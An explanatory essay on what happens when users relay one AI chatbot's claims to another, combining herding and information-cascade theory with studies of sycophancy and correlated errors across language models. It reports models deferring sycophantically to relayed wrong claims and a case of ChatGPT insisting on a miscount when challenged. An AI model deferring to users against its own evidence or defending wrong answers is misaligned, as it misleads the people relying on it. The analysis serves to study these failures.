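# Cascades when users relay one AI system's claims to another

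## How a claim travels from one AI to another through a user

People who use more than one AI chatbot sometimes take a claim from one to another. This is called a relay, whatever wording the user chooses. The system that made the claim is the first system, and the one that receives it from the user is the second system. Users usually relay a claim because they want to check it, which is sensible. But if the second system accepts the claim without checking it, the user sees two AIs agree and has no better reason to believe them. She may then pass the claim on with more confidence than it deserves. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar pattern among people for decades, under the names herding and information cascade.

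### One relay, step by step

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) recorded a wrong answer that could start such a relay. Its reporters were checking a false story that the British politician Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. They put the question to several chatbots, including Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok correctly answered that there was no ban, but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had not made. When the reporters asked again after publishing their article, Grok dropped the remark and made a new mistake: it claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. (Full Fact used the interface for developers, so someone using the ordinary app might have got a different answer.)

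The rest of the example is invented. A user who thought Mamdani was the mayor gets that second answer, so she opens another chatbot to check.

She first has to choose what to relay. Grok's answer contains at least two claims, a true one that there was no ban and a false one that Mamdani is not the mayor. If she asks only about the ban, the error goes no further. She asks about the mayor because that claim surprised her.

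The user then writes her message to the second AI. She could paste Grok's whole answer, but typing a line is quicker, and it leaves out information. Suppose Grok had hedged by writing that Mamdani "does not appear to be" the mayor. If she types "Mamdani isn't the mayor of New York, right?", she leaves out both Grok's uncertainty and the fact that the claim came from Grok. She could even put the claim inside another question, such as "If Mamdani isn't the mayor, who is?"

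The second system now answers. It may contradict her, or agree, or answer the question she asked without touching the false premise underneath it.

Finally, she draws a conclusion. If the second system agreed with Grok, she may decide that two AIs outweigh her own memory. If it disagreed, she can side with one of them, check the city's website, or go back to Grok and report that another AI contradicts it. She might also tell a friend or ask a third chatbot, so the episode may not end there.

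### Why another AI's words arrive as the user's

A chat model works from a transcript, an ordered list of messages, and generates the next one. Each message has content and a role, and most current models recognise three roles. System messages give high-level instructions, user messages contain what the person submits, and assistant messages contain what the model generated earlier. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) explains this format as background to its experiments, in which pairs of AI models solved mazes by talking to each other.

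None of these roles is meant for a different AI. Putting Grok's words in the assistant role would present them as the second system's own earlier output, and many developer interfaces reject two assistant messages in a row or a transcript that begins with one. Some popular interfaces accept only one system message, at the start, so the system role can't be used for a third party who joins later. That leaves the user role, which is also where everything a person types or pastes into an ordinary chat window goes.

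Davidson and colleagues saw a risk that a model might defer to another AI's proposal relayed by a user as if it were the user's own, because developers train models to behave in a particular way towards users, which can make them too agreeable. One way to avoid this is to write the whole dialogue as a script inside a single user message, but models are built for back-and-forth messages, and a script is unfamiliar to them. The researchers instead used a system message to tell each model that the user would act as an intermediary, and marked everything from the other model with the prefix "[other agent]:".

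That system message also told the models that the user would neither see nor modify what passed through. In an ordinary relay, the user sees all of it, changes much of it, and adds a label only if she thinks to. The second system therefore depends on her wording for source attribution, which is the information in the prompt about who made the claim, whether the user, another AI, an expert, a tool, or the model itself. This attribution can be missing or false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes claimed from authenticated provenance, and a relay normally offers only the claimed kind, so the second system cannot tell if the user misread Grok.

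### Four forms of relay, and one alternative

The same false claim can reach the second system in quite different shapes.

| Form | What the user might type | Who appears to back the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with the AI named | "Grok told me that Mamdani is not the mayor of New York. Is that right?" | Another AI |
| Paraphrase as the user's own belief | "I don't think Mamdani is the mayor of New York. Who is?" | The user |
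| Report of a result | "It looked this up and found that Mamdani isn't the mayor." | A search or a calculation |
| Challenge | "Another AI disagrees with you. Are you sure?" | Another AI, against an answer already given |
| Blind second opinion (no relay) | "Who is the mayor of New York?" | Nobody |

Quoting an answer in full keeps the most information, because the second system can also examine its reasons and links. Experiments usually give the second system less. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, mention users who paste an answer from another assistant, but they test this by adding one sentence to a multiple-choice question: "Another AI assistant chose option X." A model that follows this sentence is responding to the claim that another assistant chose that option, without any argument for it.

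A user who paraphrases a chatbot's claim to another AI system can hide where the claim came from. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses wordings such as "I believe the answer is", followed by a wrong option, which would fit a user who now believes a chatbot's claim. It also tests an intermediate version in which the user has "asked someone else". Users can also make a source sound more authoritative than it is. In one prompt from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the user claims to be a domain expert, while another prompt credits the same wrong answer to "the verified source". Those two prompts also differ in phrasing and in the position of the claim, a common problem in this kind of research because natural sentences rarely differ in only one way.

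In the third form, the user presents the claim as the output of a procedure, as in "it calculated 42". Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Checking the last digit would rule out 138 but not 137, so the second system has to use a better check or redo the sum. A chatbot can also produce a number as plain text without running a calculator, and "it calculated" could describe either case. When a model calls a tool itself, the result arrives through a separate channel. Shapira and colleagues compare this with a user merely reporting what a tool returned, and a relay is always the second kind.

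A challenge comes after the second system has answered, so that answer is already in the transcript as an assistant message. In Shapira and colleagues' version, the user asks "Are you sure?" and then backs a specific wrong option. A vaguer challenge, such as "another AI disagrees," indicates that the answer may be wrong without giving the alternative.

The alternative to all four is a blind second opinion, in which the second system answers the original question without seeing the first answer. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, recommends a routine it calls "tweedledumming", in which the user gives a second AI both the original prompt and the first AI's response, asks it to find unsupported assumptions, and pastes its corrections back into the first. The user repeats this until the two largely agree, and only then asks the second AI to answer the original question "independently".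 By that stage the second AI's transcript contains several drafts of the first AI's answer, so its opinion is not blind. A blind version needs a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and a question that does not give the first answer away.

A blind answer, which the second system gives without seeing the relayed claim, is also needed to tell whether the claim changed the system's answer or matched what it would have said anyway.

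### Terms for what the second system does

Take the questions that the second system answers correctly when asked blind, and show it a wrong claim on each. The share on which it keeps its correct answer is its resistance. Then take the questions that it gets wrong when asked blind, and show it a correct claim. The share on which it adopts the correct answer is its receptivity. In symbols, with *b* for the blind answer, *c* for the relayed claim and *a* for the answer after the relay:

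- Resistance = P(*a* is correct, given that *b* is correct and *c* is wrong)
- Receptivity = P(*a* is correct, given that *b* is wrong and *c* is correct)

A second system would show resistance if it would have named Mamdani as mayor and still did so after reading Grok's claim. It would show receptivity if it had an out-of-date answer and dropped it when the user relayed the right one. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, the journalist Frank Landymore (2026) reports a case of the opposite of receptivity, in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter e in a word and held to its answer when the user objected.

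Resistance and receptivity both need to be measured, because a system can score perfectly on one and zero on the other without judging any claims, either by never changing its answer or by accepting everything. The pairing comes from work on conformity in language models, including *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026).

Published measures do not always match these definitions. Ravikiran and Vohra count how often a model that was right under a neutral prompt switches to the wrong option that the added sentence names. Their count leaves out switches to other wrong options, even though the model has failed to resist in those cases too. They also warn that a correct answer under the neutral prompt may have been a guess.

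Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with what its user says or seems to want. For example, the second system would have named Mamdani if the user had only asked who the mayor was, but it agrees with her when she writes that she doesn't think he is. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as part of a wider process they call in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer based on information in the conversation. Much of this updating is desirable. They judge whether a revision is warranted by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. The second system can therefore reasonably accept a false report that is well documented, but may be too easily swayed if it accepts a true claim on the user's word alone.

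Kawada and Kellis use separate trials to measure whether a model can judge a claim and whether it uses that judgment. In one trial, they in effect ask the model whether 137 is correct. In the other, they ask for the value of the sum while 137 is in view. A model could pass the first and still answer 137 in the second.

Herding means following others' choices instead of one's own information or judgment. A diner is herding if she has read good reviews of an empty restaurant but chooses the crowded one next door because it is crowded. The reviews are her private signal, the information she had before she saw what others chose. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the range of answers it would give without seeing anyone else's, with the probability of each.

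Two systems can also agree without herding. Correlated errors are wrong answers that two systems share more often than chance would produce, and they can arise because the systems learned from similar material. Full Fact recorded Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepting the same fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real. One shared mistake does not establish a correlation, but it shows how a user could relay a false claim from one system to another that would have made it anyway. Resistance and receptivity do not cover this case, because the blind answer and the relayed claim are both wrong.

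### When deference becomes a cascade

A cascade is a sequence in which early choices shape later ones, so that later agreement adds little or no new information. Suppose the second system accepts Grok's mistaken claim, and the user tells a third chatbot that two AIs have confirmed it. If the third defers to the apparent majority, all three systems agree because of a single mistake by Grok.

The second system's deference does not cause a cascade unless its answer travels onward, to a third system, back to the first, or to another person who asks an AI about it. If a thousand people each relay the same false claim to the same chatbot, get a wrong answer, and close the window, the errors could do real damage. But no output has become anyone's input, and each conversation goes as it would have without the others.

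Apolitical's routine meets that condition by design, because each AI's output goes into the other's next prompt. The exchange could also produce self-correction, in which a sequence moves back towards the answers its members would give independently. This would happen if one AI objected to an error and the other accepted the objection. Apolitical expects the exchange to leave fewer unsupported assumptions, and cites research on debate between models rather than measurements of its own. But a routine that ends when both systems agree will also end when they agree on a mistake.

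### Three links to measure

Three links have to hold before relayed errors build on one another.

The first is what the user passes on: which claims she relays, in which of the four forms, and whether she keeps their hedges and sources. Users probably do not choose claims at random. Someone who relays only answers that surprise her will pass on a different mix of errors from someone who relays whatever she is about to use at work.

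The second link is how the second system responds to the claim, which resistance and receptivity describe. Researchers can easily measure this with thousands of questions and no human user, but a prompt template fixes the wording and the researcher picks the claim. A resistance figure from exam questions may not apply to the claims that real users bring, so combining it with the rate at which users relay claims would give only a rough estimate of how many errors pass from one system to the other.

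Third, errors may shrink or grow over several steps. An error can spread to more people and systems. It can also be stated more confidently within one conversation, as when a claim about who is mayor goes from "does not appear to be" to "isn't" to "two AIs confirmed it isn't". And it can lead to further false claims if the next system invents a different mayor. Measuring the effect of relaying requires comparing the result with the answers the same systems give without seeing the relayed claim, since most of them may have been wrong already.

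## What herding theory predicts

Economists have a theory for one of these links, the way errors shrink or grow over several steps. They built it to explain how people choose restaurants, medical treatments and seed corn. Its best-known result is that people who reason perfectly can still all settle on a wrong answer, even when their combined evidence is enough to find the right one.

### Why the third person ignores her own evidence

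Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, model a queue of people who each decide whether to adopt something. The model applies equally well to people deciding whether to accept a claim. The claim is initially as likely to be true as false. Each person gets one private signal, which is correct with probability *p*, above one half. Given the truth, the signals are independent of each other. Each person sees the choices of everyone before her, but not their signals. Everyone wants to be right, knows how the model works, and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Anyone left exactly undecided tosses a coin.

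*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose each signal is correct with probability *p* = 0.7. A signal in favour of the claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a signal against it multiplies them by 3/7.

Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it. Suppose she accepts the claim. Bob can then work out that her signal was favourable. If his is favourable too, he accepts. If his is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out (7/3 × 3/7 = 1), and he tosses his coin.

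Carol sees two acceptances. She knows what Ann's signal was, but Bob may have accepted on a coin toss, so she has to allow for both possibilities:

- If the claim is true, two acceptances occur with probability *p* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)/2] = *p*(1 + *p*)/2 = 0.595.
- If the claim is false, they occur with probability (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/2] = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 = 0.195.

The ratio is about 3.05 to 1, so before Carol looks at her own signal she thinks the claim is 75% likely to be true. An unfavourable signal multiplies those odds by 3/7, which leaves them at 1.31 to 1, or 57%, so she still accepts the claim. She would do so for any *p* above one half, because her odds after an unfavourable signal are (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*), which is then more than 1.

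Since Carol would have accepted whatever her signal was, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same evidence she did and also accepts, and so does everyone after him. The 1992 paper uses the word "cascade" only for this situation, in which private signals have no effect on what people choose.

If Ann and Bob had chosen differently from each other, Carol would know that their signals cancelled and would choose as if she were first. At *p* = 0.7, a pair splits this way 21% of the time. The chance that ten people choose without a cascade starting is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

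### How often everyone ends up wrong

Each pair that disagrees resets the process, so the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is the chance of a wrong pair divided by the chance of a matching pair of either kind:

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

With *p* = 0.7 this is 0.39/1.58, or 24.7%. The binomial formula gives the corresponding figures for people who answer separately and then vote.

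| Who decides, when each signal is right 70% of the time | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| Anyone late in the sequence | 24.7% |
| A majority of 3 independent answers | 21.6% |
| A majority of 11 independent answers | 7.8% |

Watching others helps a little, but the thousandth person in the queue, who can see 999 choices, is right less often than three people who answer separately and take a vote. She would almost certainly be right if she could see the 999 signals behind those choices, but the choices alone give her only 5 of the 30 percentage points of accuracy she could have gained.

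Much of the risk of a wrong cascade comes from Bob flipping a coin when he is undecided. If anyone who is exactly undecided sticks with her own signal instead, two matching choices reveal two matching signals, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. Flipping a coin gives Bob a resistance and a receptivity of 50% each, while sticking with his signal gives him 100% resistance and zero receptivity. He is right 70% of the time under either rule, so he has no reason to prefer one, but everyone after him is better off if he sticks with his signal. The 2021 survey similarly notes that someone who is slightly overconfident in her own evidence can improve the decisions of the people who follow her.

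A better-informed person at the front has the opposite effect. If Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob's contrary signal no longer cancels hers, so he follows her, and so does everybody else. The whole queue is then wrong 29% of the time instead of 24.7%, because everyone relies on Ann's signal alone. The economists call someone like Ann a fashion leader. According to the survey, which cites the Talmud, the ancient Hebrew high court, the Sanhedrin, avoided this problem by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority.

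### More than two answers

Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion, also in 1992. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) retells his restaurant example. Diners initially believe there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than B, and each has a private signal about which is better. If the first diner picks A and the second diner's signal favours B, the two signals cancel out, and the initial 51% tips the second diner towards A. Everyone goes to A, even if only the first diner's signal favoured it.

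Banerjee's main model has infinitely many options. The right answer is a point between 0 and 1, and only an exact hit earns anything. Some people have no signal. The rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they don't know which. Someone who copies an earlier choice has some chance of an exact hit, but someone who moves even slightly away from it loses that chance. So wrong choices get copied exactly. Near misses are also useless for many factual questions, such as the result of a calculation or the name of a city's mayor.

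Cascades are rarer when people can state how confident they are, provided that small changes in belief show up in what they say. Someone who says "70% likely" reveals much more about her evidence than someone who says "yes". But a few extra options may not be enough, and in one example from the 2021 survey, an extra option backfires. People answer 0 for false, 1 for true or ½ for "can't tell", and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. With signals that are right 70% of the time, the first person expects to lose 0.3 by following her signal and only 0.25 by answering ½. She therefore answers ½ whatever her signal is, which reveals nothing, and everyone after her does the same. If people can also answer ¼ ("probably false") or ¾ ("probably true"), the first person's answer reveals her signal, and the typical eventual error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

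A user who relays "does not appear to be the mayor" as "isn't the mayor" turns a graded answer into a yes-or-no one.

### When strong evidence prevents wrong herds

In the basic model, no one ever has very strong evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, allowed for stronger evidence and found that a group can settle permanently on the wrong choice if private signals have bounded strength, meaning there is a limit to how sure any one signal can make a person. If there is no limit, the group eventually settles on the right choice.

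The argument is easiest to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true, because pieces of evidence can then be added together. A person accepts the claim when *R* + *r* is above zero, where *R* is the evidence from other people's choices and *r* is the evidence from the person's own signal. In the example, *r* is always 0.85 or −0.85, and two acceptances bring *R* to 1.12. No signal can then pull the sum below zero, so *R* never changes again. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, there is always some chance that the next person has enough evidence to go against the herd. When someone does, the people after her can tell that her evidence must have been strong, and a long run in which nobody does is also informative.

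This is less reassuring than it sounds because, according to the survey, no data could distinguish a world where decisive evidence is extremely rare from one where it doesn't exist, and learning can be very slow even when it is certain to succeed.

The result also depends on evidence taking no effort to get. Suppose that each person in the basic model has to make a small effort to get her signal. Ann does so, if the effort is small enough, and makes her choice. Bob knows that his signal could at most bring him to a tie with hers, and could never make copying her the worse bet, so he copies her without getting it. Everyone after him does the same, so they are all wrong whenever Ann is, which is 30% of the time. In richer models too, according to the survey, the guarantee disappears if everyone has to make even a small effort to gather evidence. Being able to check is not enough if people can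 save effort by trusting whoever went before.

### Why these cascades are fragile

A cascade in the basic model rests on very little evidence, however many people join it. Everyone knows that the followers added none, so the odds are still the 3.05 to 1 that Carol started with.

Suppose that after a thousand people have accepted a false claim, someone publishes evidence against it that is as reliable as one private signal. The odds that the claim is true drop to 1.31 to 1. If the next person's own signal is also unfavourable, the odds drop to 0.56 to 1 and she rejects the claim. If her signal is favourable, she accepts it. Her choice depends on her own evidence again, so the people after her can learn from what she chooses.

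In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much occasional public evidence helps when a thousand people decide in turn, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the last person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one release of public evidence, and to 98% with an average of ten. They cite a possible real case from a New Mexico village, where 84 maize growers were offered a high-yielding hybrid seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided they didn't like the taste.

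However, weak public evidence can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen, because it starts a cascade at once. After a cascade has begun, such evidence can't do this harm because people's choices have already stopped carrying information.

Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it has changed. The next person goes back to following her own signal, and the chance that the group eventually reverses its choice is more than 9%. For a question such as who the mayor is, a sensible reader should always allow for the possibility that the answer has changed.

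### Counting the same evidence twice

The fragility of cascades depends on everyone knowing that followers are copying others. Eyster and Rabin drop that assumption. In their model, people naively treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal, forgetting that she was also watching others. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the example of a shopper who thinks that every buyer of a popular new product has a separate reason to like it. When a hundred diners in a row pick restaurant A, someone who reasons correctly infers about two signals in its favour, while a naive diner infers a hundred.

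Suppose people announce their probabilities instead of just choosing, and each signal is still right 70% of the time. The first two signals favour the claim and the next two oppose it.

| Person | Private signal | Probability announced by someone who reasons correctly | Probability announced by someone naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | For | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Against | 70% | 84% |
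| 4 | Against | 50% | 97% |

After four people, the evidence is evenly balanced, but the naive fourth person is 97% sure. She has counted the first signal four times: once from the first person, once from the second, whose view already included it, and twice from the third, whose view included it twice. This count doubles with each new person.

Eyster and Rabin test this in a setting where people who reason correctly always reach the truth, because signals can be arbitrarily strong and everyone's exact belief is visible. In simulations, the naive group became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. They also prove that naive beliefs always end up certain of either the right or the wrong answer. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) repairs a gap in the proof without changing the conclusion.

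Naive followers make a worse kind of error than people in an ordinary cascade, because they become overconfident. With even starting odds, someone who reasons correctly from others' choices will end up 99% sure of a wrong answer at most about 1% of the time. Carol's followers are wrong a quarter of the time, but they are only 75% sure. Naive followers in the same queue make the same choices but become surer with every person who joins, so a modest piece of public evidence no longer changes their minds. Watching others can even leave them worse off than knowing nothing. If the penalty is the fourth power of the distance from the truth, which weights confident mistakes heavily, Eyster and Rabin's naive group does worse on average than someone who always answers 50%.

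Naive people do as well as anyone in one case, when each person sees only the belief announced by the person just before her, because they then have no earlier announcements to count again. So when a user relays claims between AI systems, passing on only the latest answer, with its stated confidence, is safer than passing on the whole history of who agreed.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, study a closely related mistake among people who talk to each other repeatedly. They call it persuasion bias, a failure to allow for repetition in what one hears, which can include one's own opinion coming back. Suppose a user is 70% sure of something and tells a friend who knows nothing about it. The friend takes her word for it and later tells her that he is 70% sure too. If she treats this as separate evidence, she becomes 84%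 sure, even though he has given her no new information.

In this model, a person's influence over the group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is. In a small example structured like relay, a user consults two advisers who never talk to each other. In every round, she averages her opinion equally with both of theirs, and each adviser averages his equally with hers. All three eventually agree, but her starting opinion gets 3/7 of the weight and theirs get 2/7 each. If all three were equally well informed at the start, each opinion should have gotten a third, so her extra weight comes only from being in the middle.

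### How relay differs from the models

Most relays are short, which makes a strict cascade less likely. The second system usually sees only one earlier claim, and in the basic model, one claim from an equally reliable source exactly offsets a person's own contrary evidence, leaving them undecided. The balance could tip if the second system regards the source as slightly better informed than itself, which would make the first system a fashion leader. It could also tip if the user says she agrees, as in "Grok says Mamdani isn't the mayor, and I think so too". If she got the idea from Grok, her agreement looks like a second signal but adds no independent evidence.

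Bob saw only Ann's choice, but an AI system can also see the reasons for an answer. If the user pastes the first answer in full and the second system weighs the evidence in it, the exchange is closer to the case in which all signals are visible and errors cancel out. Wrong cascades can still form when only some of the reasons are passed on. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version of the model in which everyone sees all the earlier choices plus the private signal of the person just before them. Wrong cascades form there too and can last forever, because enough accumulated choices outweigh two signals just as they outweigh one. A user recreates that version by pasting one AI's reasoning and mentioning that two others agreed with it. Typing only a one-line answer recreates the original model, in which Bob sees Ann's choice without her reasons.

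For some questions, a second system can get nearly conclusive evidence. It can redo a sum or look up who holds an office, and a proper check should expose a wrong claim about either. This makes cascades less likely, but only when the system checks. Searches take time and money, and a system that skips them when the answer seems settled is acting like Bob when he has to pay for a signal.

Unlike everyone in the 1992 model, the second system also doesn't know who saw what. "Two AIs agree" could describe two independent answers, or one answer and a copy of it. In a model by the economist J. Aislinn Bohren, described in the survey, some people decide without seeing others' choices, the rest watch others, and nobody can tell which is which. If the watchers have roughly the right idea of how common copying is, the independent decisions eventually correct any wrong cascade. If they badly underestimate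 copying, they can become certain of something false. If they badly overestimate it, they never settle on a belief. A user could supply the missing information by writing that the other AI agreed after seeing the first one's answer, but few people would think to do so.

A chatbot may also not weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. A sycophantic one may defer to a relayed claim even when its own evidence is stronger, which starts a cascade sooner than the theory predicts. A stubborn one is less useful to the person asking, but its answer reflects only its own evidence, as Bob's does when he sticks with his signal.

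Users may also return to a system they have already asked, whereas in the 1992 model everyone chooses once. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns indefinitely, each with a new signal every time. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, yet if they are naive, all three may become certain of the wrong answer. Remembering their own earlier choices slows the overcounting, so the weight on early signals grows by a factor of about 1.6 per turn instead of 2. A chatbot in a new conversation, with memory switched off, has no record that a claim the user brings back was its own. It may also have no new signal to add, since a second answer from the same model draws on the same training. Both differences make a lasting error more likely than in Eyster and Rabin's version.

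Finally, the errors of AI systems are not independent. In herding models, one wrong signal doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, so someone with contrary evidence turns up before long. Systems with correlated errors may all lack that evidence, so fewer of them could break a cascade that starts from a shared mistake. Correlation also makes answers given without seeing the others less valuable. If eleven systems were each wrong 30% of the time and made exactly the same errors, their majority would also be wrong 30% of the time. A system that accounted for this would give less weight to a run of agreement and be slower to join it, while one that treated each answer as separate evidence would overcount the evidence, as the naive diner does.

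## How much a second AI's agreement is worth

A second AI's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second would probably have disagreed with a wrong answer. It may fail to disagree because it makes the same mistake independently, or because it sees the first answer and goes along with it. Researchers can measure shared mistakes without relaying any answers, by giving many systems the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

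### How often two systems make the same mistake

A false confirmation occurs when both systems are wrong on the same question and give the same wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) treat these as separate probabilities. They multiply the chance that both models fail, given that at least one does, by the chance that they then give the same answer.

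Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

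Even independent models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of the mistaken answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two independent models that both get it wrong will match 53.5% of the time. So part of the 60% may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. A user who hears the same mistake twice is misled whether the match comes from the question or from similarity between the models.

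Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for a different problem, which is that two accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected figure is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Zero means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the band, the more similar the mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of it, since Goel and colleagues saw only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

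Both studies date from early to mid 2025. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, asking GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies to a prompt was better. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A formula set out by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turns such a correlation into something a user can interpret. If the two error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

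P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on 4.8%, so each shares about 60% of its mistakes with the other. Each question has only two possible answers, so when both judges are wrong, they give the same answer. When these correlated judges agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for one judge alone and 99% for two independent judges who agree.

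Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models, which had to accept or reject claims without reasoning first. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On a fourth, made of simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", the share was under 3%. Each true claim came with a false counterpart, so the tests probably contained a higher share of false claims than a chatbot's answers do. Asking both models about the opposite claim as well exposes some of the errors, because a model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. But this check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

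The format of the question also matters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition mathematics problems with no answer options, and no model solved 17 of them (5.2%). When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from graduate-level science questions, the share that every model failed rose to 12.7%. People rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often two systems fail on the same question. They may also overstate how often the wrong answers match, since an open question has more possible wrong answers. The lower matching rate on Hugging Face's ten-option questions fits this, though that leaderboard also covers different models.

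Some shared errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models forecasting 568 events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. Some of that correlation is bad luck, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the problems students were having in 100 maths tutoring dialogues. Their agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another and 0.52 to 0.60 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models could be sharing a mistake or a reasonable reading that the human labellers didn't choose.

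### Asking another company's AI

Asking the same model again adds the least evidence that a claim is true. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all the questions, so agreement among the model's answers was almost no evidence that they were right.

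Agreement from a different model is worth more than agreement from the same model, but choosing one from a different company adds surprisingly little. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 across families. Chen found 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and almost no gap on a harder set. Among the newest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

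A drop in the correlation between two models' errors may not help much, because the chance that both accept a false claim also depends on each model's error rate. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models a user picks matters far more than whether one company made both.

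Hossain and colleagues did find one kind of pair with nearly independent errors, a frontier model and a small downloadable one, with an error correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time. If the frontier judge is right 92% of the time, the formula gives about a 94% chance that a verdict they agree on is right, nearly as good as agreement from a second frontier judge. However, few users would keep consulting the small model for long, because it contradicts the frontier one on a third of the questions and is wrong in about seven of every eight of those disputes.

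Choosing models more carefully for their differences has a modest benefit. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models whose replies to ordinary chat prompts differed in structure, then had each group answer ten unrelated benchmarks by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

Adding more systems helps less when their errors are correlated. With *n* systems and an average error correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent opinions is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though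 at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

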